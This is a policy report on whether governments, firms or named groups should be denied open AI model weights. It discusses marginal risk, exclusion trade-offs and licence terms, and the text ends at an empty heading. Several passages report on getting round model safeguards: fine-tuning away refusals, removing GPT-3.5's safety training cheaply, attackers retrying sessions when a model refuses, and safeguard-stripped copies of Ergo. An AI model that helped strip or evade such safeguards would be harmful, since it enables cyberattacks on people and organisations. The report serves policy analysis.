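# Who should have access to open AI model weights: different rules for governments, private firms and named groups

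## What open weights are and why recipients are distinguished

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Those numbers determine the model's output for a given input, so a person who has them has the model. The companies behind ChatGPT and most other well-known AI products instead keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests there. A company can close a customer's account, but it cannot take back weights that someone has downloaded.

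This difference lies behind a policy debate about recipients, the people, firms, agencies and states that would receive the weights. One question is whether a public agency should follow different rules from a company when it shares weights or hires firms that use open models. The other is whether particular people, organisations or countries should be denied weights that everybody else may have.

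### What a holder of weights can do

A language model turns a question into an answer through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The developer sets them by running the model on enormous quantities of text and adjusting the numbers until the output serves the developer's purpose. This process accounts for nearly all the expense and produces a set of files, which can be very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the Chinese company's newest open model in the three-trillion-parameter class.

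An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data and much of the code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. This matters little for deciding who should receive a model, because the weights alone are enough to use and change it.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own or rented computers. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, counts this among the main benefits of openness because a hospital or bank can process confidential records with the model without showing them to another company. The same privacy also hides misuse, since the developer cannot see what anyone is doing with the model.

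A holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. This costs far less than the original training, and NTIA expected the difference in cost to keep growing. Users can add text in a language the developer neglected, or train away the refusals the developer built in. Users also get round the safeguards of server-based models, mostly with cleverly worded prompts known as jailbreaks, but the provider of such a model can screen the traffic and respond. NTIA found that these countermeasures do not work reliably on a model whose weights are public. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

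Finally, a holder can copy the weights and pass them on. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server, where each downloader also supplies the file to others. Hugging Face, the main website for distributing open models, can delete a model's page but not the copies people have already made. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", and NTIA concluded that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed".

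Very large models are a partial exception. A model with trillions of parameters needs the hardware found in commercial data centres, and NTIA suggested that this makes legal measures such as takedown requests somewhat more effective against the largest models. But a state or big company with its own data centre can run such a model without anyone else's consent. Smaller models also catch up. A 2025 analysis listed in *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models of a year earlier or less.

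Nobody can physically keep model weights from a recipient once they are public. A law can still forbid someone to use them, and may deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does not stop the download. If the developer gives the weights to only a few recipients, they could still reach everyone the developer turned away through any of those recipients.

### Degrees of access

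Between keeping weights secret and posting them for all, developers have several intermediate choices.

| Degree of access | What the recipient gets | Whom the developer can refuse | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the provider's servers | Any customer | The provider can monitor use and end it |
| Sandbox | A closed environment for experiments, without the raw weights | Any applicant | The operator can monitor use and end it |
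| Vetted access | The weights, after checks on identity and purpose | Applicants who fail the checks | A contract, but no recall |
| Gated release without review | The weights, after the recipient fills in a form or accepts terms | Few people, since nobody checks the answers | The terms, but no recall |
| Unrestricted download | The weights | Nobody | None beyond whatever the licence says |

The main divide in the table is between the sandbox and vetted access, because under vetted access the weights leave the developer's control. Özcan and colleagues still recommend vetted downloads for models that are too dangerous for general release but useful to science. Their precedents are medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data to credentialed researchers and require them to meet security standards. NTIA describes another option, staged release, in which the developer widens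 access step by step and watches for problems at each stage.

Licence terms vary independently of these degrees. A model that anyone can download for free may still have a licence that limits what its users may do. Epoch AI sorts open models into "restricted use" and "unrestricted", and lists Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted use and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. This report counts both as open-weight models because anyone can download their weights.

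A model can move along the scale, but only toward wider access. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted the company's promise to publish the weights by 4 November, which it did. For those twelve days, Moonshot could have refused any customer access to the model. It can still refuse customers its own service, but they can now get the same model elsewhere.

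Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Firms such as Fireworks and Together run open models on their servers and sell access, and Epoch AI tested several Chinese models through them. These hosts can screen their customers much as OpenAI can, but screening does little to hinder a determined customer, because anyone with the hardware can still download the weights and run the model.

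### Three ways of sorting recipients

A rule that distinguishes recipients has to say what it sorts them by. Existing rules and proposals use three criteria.

Some rules depend on the type of organization, especially whether it is public or private. Procurement rules are the clearest example, since they govern what government agencies may buy but leave private companies free to choose.

A second criterion is nationality or place. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries in order to slow their development of military AI. NTIA observed that open weights could undercut this policy, because a country that downloads a finished model does not need the chips to train one.

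Other rules single out recipients by name, or at least individually. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted specific state-affiliated groups that were using ChatGPT for cyber operations. It could do this partly because it ran the model itself and could see the groups' accounts. If the groups had been running downloaded weights, OpenAI would have had no accounts to close. NTIA also concluded from the case that hostile groups may use closed models even when open ones are available.

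The criteria often overlap. A group that works for a foreign intelligence service falls under all three, and a single vetting form may cover an applicant's employer, country and identity.

### The questions NTIA asked in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to consult on powerful models with widely available weights. The task fell to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In February 2024, NTIA published a request for public comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, with nine numbered questions divided into dozens of parts. The agency asked, among other things, whether weights should count as "widely available" once 10,000 entities have them, once a million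 do, or only after open publication.

Two parts of the seventh question concern recipients directly. One of them, 7(f), is whether there should "be different standards for government as opposed to private industry" when sharing the weights of open models and when contracting with companies that use them. An agency could reasonably want strict rules for one activity and none for the other, because they raise different concerns. In sharing weights, the government may be the publisher or the recipient, and the concern is where the weights end up. When it contracts with a company, it is a customer and needs to know whether the supplier's model is fit for public work.

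Question 7(j) asked whether there are "particular individuals/entities who should or should not have access" to open-weight models, and if so, why and under what circumstances. A model is no longer open in the ordinary sense if some people cannot get its weights. A person who answers yes must therefore either give up unrestricted download for that model or settle for a legal prohibition without a barrier to prevent downloads.

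NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It considered restricting weights, monitoring the field, and accepting or promoting openness, and chose monitoring. It found that the evidence did not show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the power to restrict certain classes of models if their marginal risk (the added danger over existing alternatives) substantially outweighed the benefits. A ban then would have prevented much of the research that could show whether a ban was necessary, and it might have achieved little if other countries kept publishing weights.

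NTIA answered neither 7(f) nor 7(j) directly. On government and industry, it came closest when it listed procurement rules, alongside subsidies, as a way the state could support open models, but it did not say whether agencies need a stricter or looser standard than firms. On exclusion, the report mentions access for vetted researchers as a possibility and says the government could set guidelines on which capabilities developers make available "and to whom". It devotes several pages to the danger that "countries of concern" might build military systems on American weights, but never says which recipients a developer should admit or refuse.

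The appendix to the report helps to explain this gap. It works through an imaginary case in which a model helps someone build a weapon, and it sorts people from holders of a specialised doctorate down to the average adult. The sorting is used to measure how dangerous the model is, not to decide who may download it. If a person with a master's degree could build the weapon from materials sold openly by a specialist supplier, the suggested response is to restrict that class of models or the materials. NTIA was choosing between models, and its method did not cover questions about recipients.

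The recommendation is no longer current. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A voluntary 2026 White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### How far open models trail closed ones

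NTIA also asked the government to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. This interval limits what any exclusion can achieve, because a recipient turned away by companies with closed models has to wait about that long for a comparable open model, which nobody can withhold.

The best open model is about three months behind closed models, according to the newest measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open model's score on 3 December 2026, on an index that combines many tests, and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when its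 weights were released in November, and by this method the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

Other measurements of the lag are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 study. In October 2026 it estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, regards the cyber gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute put that gap at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months.

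The shortest estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, which may account for some of the difference. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Still, all of the measured lags are under a year.

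The best open models now come mostly from China, where Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published strong ones. The leading American open model in December 2026 is Amazon's Ergo, released on the first of the month. Raschka places it 177 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi. As recently as 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed abroad, and it feared that rival states would use American weights. Today, a US rule about who may receive American weights would not affect the strongest open model, because a Chinese company has already published it for anyone to download.

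## When excluding a recipient prevents more harm than it causes

NTIA judged models by their marginal risk. A decision about a recipient must also account for the harm of refusing access. Refusing weights to a group may stop the few members who would do harm with them, but it also deprives the rest of a useful tool, so the refusal is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### Marginal risk, step by step

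In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. They argue that a model's ability to do something dangerous does not show that releasing it adds danger. If a language model gives accurate facts about pandemic pathogens, but a web search turns up the same facts, releasing the model adds little danger.

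They wrote the steps for models, but each has a counterpart for recipients.

| Step | Question about a model | Counterpart for a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | What is the misuse, who would commit it, and how? | What would this person or group do with the weights, and have they the skill and hardware? |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models? | How much harm can the recipient do already? |
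| Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | What restrains this recipient now, such as policing or sanctions? |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the model add to existing tools and closed models? | What do these weights add to the next best model the recipient can get? |
| Ease of defence | How easily can defenders adapt? | Is it easier to protect the targets than to keep the weights from the recipient? |
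| Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the estimate take for granted? | How certain are the recipient's identity and intentions? |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the danger, although the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

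They also worked through two cases themselves and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had owned such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop, and several incidents had already done clear harm. Anyone who argues for excluding a recipient therefore has to specify which harm the exclusion is meant to prevent.

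The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison made at release can become outdated, since later fine-tuning may weaken the model's protections.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk. Deciding whether to exclude a recipient also requires weighing the two.

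### Adding the benefits

The net effect of excluding a group can be written as a short formula:

**N[m q D − (1 − m) c B]**

- *N* is the number of people in the group.
- *m* is the share of them who would misuse the model.
- *q* is the chance that the exclusion really keeps the weights from a misuser.
- *D* is the extra harm each misuser would do with the weights.
- *c* is the share of legitimate users whom the exclusion really blocks.
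- *B* is the benefit each blocked legitimate user loses.

The first product inside the brackets is the harm prevented per member of the group, and the second is the benefit lost per member. If the result is positive, excluding the group does more good than harm.

Both *D* and *B* depend on what other models are available. A misuser who can get an equally good model elsewhere does no extra harm with this one, so *D* is zero. Likewise, a scientist who can switch to an equally good model loses only the effort of switching. Researchers now have many substitutes. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers relying on a single model family, Chinese-developed models made up 61% of the open-weight choices in 2026, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. When substitutes are this good, excluding someone from one developer's weights has little effect, good or bad.

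The numbers in this example of the formula are invented. Suppose a developer is considering excluding a group of 10,000 people, ten of whom would misuse the model (*m* = 0.001), each doing $5 million of extra harm. The exclusion would block 90% of the legitimate users (*c* = 0.9), who would lose $2,000 each, or about $18 million in all. It would therefore prevent more harm than it causes only if it stopped at least four of the ten misusers.

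| Chance of stopping a misuser (*q*) | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10 million | $18 million | Loss of $8 million |
| 0.36 | $18 million | $18 million | About zero |
| 0.8 | $40 million | $18 million | Gain of $22 million |

In practice *c* is likely to be higher than *q*, because people with honest purposes tend to obey rules and people with dishonest ones look for a way round them. The ratio of *q* to *c* matters more than either figure alone, since a rule that everybody ignores prevents no harm but also causes almost none. With the figures above, exclusion prevents more harm than it causes only if it stops misusers at least 40% as often as it stops legitimate users.

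The answer is also very sensitive to *m*, the number of misusers. At *q* = 0.2, exclusion loses $8 million if the group contains ten misusers and breaks even if it contains eighteen. Nobody can predict the number of misusers in a population of 10,000 that precisely. So for a large and mostly innocent group, we can use the formula to work out what a supporter of exclusion would have to believe more reliably than to prove that exclusion is justified.

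### Excluding one named person

The result is very different for an individual about whom something is known. If one person has an even chance of misusing the model (*m* = 0.5) and the other figures stay the same, the expected loss of benefit from exclusion is $900 and the expected harm from misuse is $2.5 million. Exclusion is then worth trying if its chance of working (*q*) is above about 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

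Exclusions by name are easy to justify because they affect few innocent people, and because evidence about a particular person can raise *m* far above its level in any nationality or profession. They are also hard to make effective. Anyone a developer turns away can give a false name, ask a friend to request the weights or find a copy elsewhere, and even careful checks fail if an approved recipient leaks the files.

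To stop one named person, a developer would have to check everyone who asks for the weights. The formula leaves out the cost of these checks to people nobody wants to exclude. If, in the invented example, checks cost each of 10,000 other applicants $50 in time and trouble, the total is $500,000, and the break-even *q* for excluding the one person rises from 0.0004 to about 0.2.

A longer list lowers the break-even *q* because the same checks screen for more people. With a hundred such people on the list, it would fall to about 0.002. A government list of foreign parties, such as the US Entity List, can have this effect. But no list helps if the same weights are available elsewhere without a check.

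### Chinese military researchers and Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report from November 2024, describes the best-known case of an unwanted recipient. Six Chinese researchers wrote in a paper that they had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for commanders making operational decisions. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command.

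How well ChatBIT worked is uncertain. The researchers wrote that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or whether anyone had put the system into service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The team had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train most such models, though she had an interest in playing the matter down. Cheung (2024) took ChatBIT more seriously in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, writing that it appeared to succeed in demonstrations. The episode proves that PLA researchers could get Llama and wanted to use it, but not that the model gave them a military advantage.

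If military use by a rival state counts as misuse, this is a nearly ideal case for exclusion on *m*, because an army research institute is very likely to use a model for the army and few innocent people would suffer from the refusal. The problem was *q*, because Meta had published the weights and had little means of enforcing its terms, which already prohibited military use. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Pomfret and Pang he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar".

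A ban on military institutes alone would have missed part of the team, which included researchers from Minzu University and the Beijing Institute of Technology. A ban on all Chinese research bodies might have reached more of the people involved, but it would have done more harm by excluding many other institutions. CSET had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published work related to general AI.

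Since then *D* has shrunk as well. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Qwen. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province sought a training ground for cyber operations. The system had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and provide "intelligent attack". According to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), the PLA is adopting homegrown systems to speed its shift towards what it calls intelligentized warfare. Meta had made a similar point in 2024, when it told Reuters that one outdated American model was irrelevant beside China's own spending on AI. The argument suited Meta, but the tenders have since supported it. Refusing the PLA an American model now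 would deny it very little, unless the model were clearly better than anything China publishes.

### Criminals and cheap open models

Attacks on computer systems give better evidence of actual harm. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a November post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step with little human direction. Security testers developed these programs to probe their clients' defences, and attackers have adopted them.

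The agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, with effects ranging from outages to the takeover of systems. According to the post, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a provider's servers.

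Johnson also reports an example from CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks dozens of groups using AI in this way. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a flaw in the organisation's database software. Eric Loui, an analyst at the company, said that groups often use older models such as DeepSeek's because their safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker starts a new session and tries again.

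These reports make part of Kapoor and colleagues' assessment of cybersecurity out of date. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws, and they estimated that the risk was low on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. The NCSC's David Chismon has since warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

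Even so, *D* is only part of the damage from these attacks. The NCSC said that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability and exploit no new weaknesses. The tools instead make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker without open models could still use the illegal resellers, but would probably get fewer attempts for the same money, and the provider might notice.

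Exclusion would do little to stop these attackers, because a developer rarely knows who they are beforehand. Attackers and honest security testers use the same software, so a developer cannot tell them apart by their stated purpose. The older DeepSeek models are also public.

Protecting the targets looks more promising, and the fifth step of the framework is meant to show this. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, although Martin reports that the agency warns later attack frameworks may be stealthier.

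### Use that moves out of sight

Some critics think exclusion causes harm that the formula leaves out. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might hardly fall.

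Much of Gomes's evidence concerns people evading restrictions on things other than model weights. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled Nvidia chips in the eight months to May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation prohibited. Weights are far easier to smuggle than chips, so evasion should be more common. On the other hand, people who run downloaded weights at home were already invisible before the restriction. Visibility would be lost mainly over people who now use open models through commercial hosts, which can see their customers. Those people might move to private machines if the hosts turned them away.

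Gomes accepts that a restriction drives fewer people underground if it comes with an alternative, such as subsidised, monitored cloud access. Decent hosted access also reduces what legitimate users lose by not having the weights. This lowers *B*, so the exclusion can pass the test at a lower *q*.

Gomes also disputes that closed models are much safer. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They needed ten examples and less than $0.20. If someone can do the same to a current closed model, withholding open weights prevents less harm than it seems to. But unlike someone running open weights on their own hardware, the customer of a hosted service leaves a record with the provider and can lose the account.

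### The burden on poorer countries

Gomes also objects that the harm from exclusion falls on countries with little computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI requires. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Most other countries cannot train an advanced model, but they can download someone else's small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own language and institutions. Without it, a health ministry would have to use something weaker or send its data to a company abroad.

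*B* is higher where the alternatives are worse, which can reverse the result. If each blocked user in the invented example loses $5,000 instead of $2,000, the break-even *q* rises from 0.36 to about 0.9. An exclusion that covers a whole poor country would then have to stop about nine in ten misusers to be worthwhile. Dollar figures probably also understate the loss, because the same sum matters more to a poor user than to a rich one.

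Cheap hosted models weaken this objection somewhat. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Many users who were denied the weights could therefore use a hosted model instead at little expense. Gomes replies that cheap access still leaves a country dependent on foreign providers that handle its data. This is a strong point for a government or a hospital, but less so for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

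### How much inconvenience deters

Excluding a recipient can be worthwhile even if determined people still find a copy. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the journalist Tony Peng's view that an American ban on open weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. Governments ban guns and pirated films although some people get them anyway. Most people who want a model's weights go to a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would remain available on the kinds of sites that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary firms do not use.

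MacCarthy defends a ban on models that have failed a safety assessment, but calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. When a model is dangerous even in ordinary hands, because it might attack other systems by accident, keeping ordinary firms away from it prevents harm. When a model is safe in most hands and the aim is to exclude a few bad users, driving away ordinary firms counts as harm, and deterrence counts as a benefit only if it works on the misusers.

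Exclusion probably works on some recipients, but a foreign intelligence service will not give up because a download page has been removed. Kapoor and colleagues observed that people without expertise could produce sexual images much more easily once someone else had shared a model fine-tuned for the purpose. Many of these users depend on that convenience. They thought it impossible to stop the spread of the underlying image models, but feasible to crack down on the distribution of versions tailored for abuse.

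Such differences can make an average *q* misleading. Suppose that eight of the ten misusers in the invented example are casual and would each do $1.25 million of harm, while the other two are determined and would each do $20 million, so the average is still $5 million. If the exclusion deters half of the casual misusers and neither of the determined ones, it stops four out of ten. That is above the break-even point of 0.36, so the formula gives a gain of about $2 million. But the exclusion prevents only $5 million of harm, at a cost of $18 million. Before relying on deterrence, a rule-maker needs to know whether it would stop the people who would do most of the harm.

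There is little research on that question. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, notes that few researchers have examined what draws users to open models or puts them off. MacCarthy's comparison with guns and piracy makes some deterrence plausible, but it gives no figure for *q*, and the gun example favors the argument because guns, unlike model weights, can't be copied in minutes. MacCarthy also concedes that American law cannot easily reach companies and customers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China to close that gap.

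## Licences that exclude particular users

The easiest way to exclude a user is through the licence, the legal text that accompanies the weights. An excluded company can still download the files, but it does so without permission.

### How a licence sorts users

Under copyright, anyone who wants to copy a work needs its owner's permission. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for its Kimi K2 model, grants the right to use, copy, modify and sell the software "subject to the following conditions". Users don't have to contact Moonshot as long as they meet the conditions. If they break them, they lose the permission, and any further copying is infringement, if copyright covers weights at all. Meta's licence for its Llama models also lets Meta end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model.

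A developer's licence can exclude a class of people, or it can allow everyone but forbid certain uses. Some developers do neither. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. The technology news site GeekWire noted that this let any cloud provider offer the models, even though Microsoft held exclusive cloud rights to OpenAI's hosted service.

### Exclusion by size

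Llama's licence excludes very large companies. If a company's products had more than "700 million monthly active users" in the month before a model's release, it has no rights to the model unless Meta grants them, which Meta may refuse to do. Only that month counts, so a start-up that later grows past the limit keeps its rights. In practice the clause applies to a handful of Meta's largest competitors.

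Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) sets a far lower threshold. It states that "You are not authorized to exercise any rights under this license" if a user's company has worldwide revenue above $20 million a month. Because the clause also counts an employer's revenue, a literal reading excludes an engineer at a large bank who wants to try the model at home. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model including open source* notes that the clause also covers internal use and fine-tuned versions, whoever hosts them. Companies above the threshold must buy a separate licence or pay to use Mistral's hosted service.

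Clauses that exclude companies above a certain size protect revenue and have little to do with safety. A company's size is a poor guide to whether it will misuse a model, but it is easy to verify, and companies above the threshold have legal departments that read licences.

### Exclusion by place

When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it withheld the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The company had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. People in Europe could still use products that other companies built on the models. All the Llama 4 models released in April 2025 were multimodal, so the exclusion covered them all.

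Tencent's licence forbids using its Hunyuan models or their outputs outside a "Territory" that covers the world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. This restriction depends on where the models are used, whereas Llama 4's depends on where the user is based. An American company's engineer on a trip to Paris may therefore use Llama 4 but not Hunyuan, and a French company's engineer has no rights to Llama 4 even while working in Texas, where Hunyuan is allowed.

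A developer that excludes a region hopes to avoid legal duties there, and users in the region lose the right to use the model. Neither company was trying to keep a dangerous tool from Europeans. Meta's clause mentions only individuals and companies, so it is unclear whether it covers a European ministry.

### Exclusion by purpose

Llama's acceptable use policy, which is part of its licence, prohibits use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, also banned military use "in any way". DeepSeek dropped the restriction in 2025 when it moved to the MIT licence, which does not restrict what the model is used for. The Chinese military's use of Llama, described above, shows that such a ban does little to stop an army that has the files.

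A ban on a purpose applies to a person only while they are using the model for that purpose. The developer usually learns of a violation only if the user publishes the work, as the Chinese researchers did.

Even public violations are common. Amazon's licence for Ergo forbids users to deliberately circumvent the model's safeguards. Versions with the safeguards removed were circulating on Hugging Face by the day after the release, according to *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick.

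### Meta's exception for governments

On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on the Chinese military chatbot, Meta announced that American national security agencies could use Llama. The permission also covered their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen. Meta made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

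Meta kept the ban in its policy for Llama 4, so defence companies outside these arrangements were still bound by a rule that no longer applied to the Pentagon. This is one answer to NTIA's question about different standards for government and industry. It favours government, because Meta gave certain states and their chosen suppliers a permission that it denied to other firms.

Meta justified the exception by appealing to American security and competition with China. I think the better argument is that lawyers at American agencies would have stopped them from using Llama in breach of its licence, while researchers at Chinese military institutes used it anyway. Without the exception, the ban mostly restrained the armed forces that Meta was willing to help. The exception let those forces use Llama, but it did nothing to keep the model from anyone else.

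### Three current licences

The licences for the newest large open models distinguish instead between companies that rent a model out and everyone else. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists a licence under the model's own name. The table gives the terms Moonshot wrote in July 2026 for its predecessor, K3, and those for K3.1 Pro may differ. The terms for Mistral's model come from KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

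| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Terms for other users |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies that host models for customers, if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Free use, but very large products must display the model's name |
| Mistral Large 4 | Companies that host models for customers, whatever their revenue | Free use, with the licence notice on any copy passed on |
| Amazon Ergo | Companies that host models for customers, if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Free use within Amazon's acceptable use policy |

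Moonshot's licences have become much stricter. The earlier K2 licence, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), required only that products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence requires a host whose corporate group exceeds a revenue threshold to reach an agreement with Moonshot "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose". On that wording, such a host needs Moonshot's consent even to put K3 into an unrelated product. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

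Under Mistral's licence, a company counts as a host if its customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", but the licence does not define how much control that is. A document search tool that uses Large 4 is clearly allowed, while a product in which customers can type almost any prompt might not be. KIberblick advises makers of such products to ask Mistral first.

A government agency or bank that runs one of these models for its own staff needs no separate agreement. The developers single out companies that host the models for others because those companies compete with them for paying customers. Amazon, for example, sells access to Ergo through its own cloud service, and a rival cloud could charge less for the same model because it had not paid to train it.

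### The open-source rule against discrimination

None of these licences would qualify as open source. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998, sets ten criteria for software licences. The fifth is that a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons", and the sixth forbids restrictions on fields of use, such as business or genetic research. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, took a similar view of models, telling NTIA that "open" should mean available to anyone for any purpose, and that models with restrictions are only "partially open".

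The Initiative justifies both rules by arguing that software improves fastest when the widest range of people can contribute to it, and that a ban on commercial use keeps out companies that would otherwise join in. Where export law restricts a program, the licence may remind users to obey the law, but it may not include the restriction. This leaves governments to decide whom to exclude, and they can change that decision for every program at once.

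The University of California, Berkeley, once released a circuit design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, thought the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but pointed out that the clause remained in force after apartheid ended and that people who built on the program still had to pass it on.

There are two main arguments for departing from the rule. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers know their models' limits and dangers and should be able to forbid harmful uses, especially where legislation has not caught up. The second argument is that training a large model is expensive, and a developer that cannot stop cloud companies from taking the hosting revenue may stop publishing weights.

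The financial argument is stronger than the argument from harm because it relies on large companies, which usually comply with licences, whereas the argument from harm relies on a licence influencing people who already intend to do something harmful and often illegal. A use restriction may still help with people who have no such intention. For example, a hospital may well follow the requirement in Ergo's licence for human oversight of medical decisions.

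### Whether copyright covers weights

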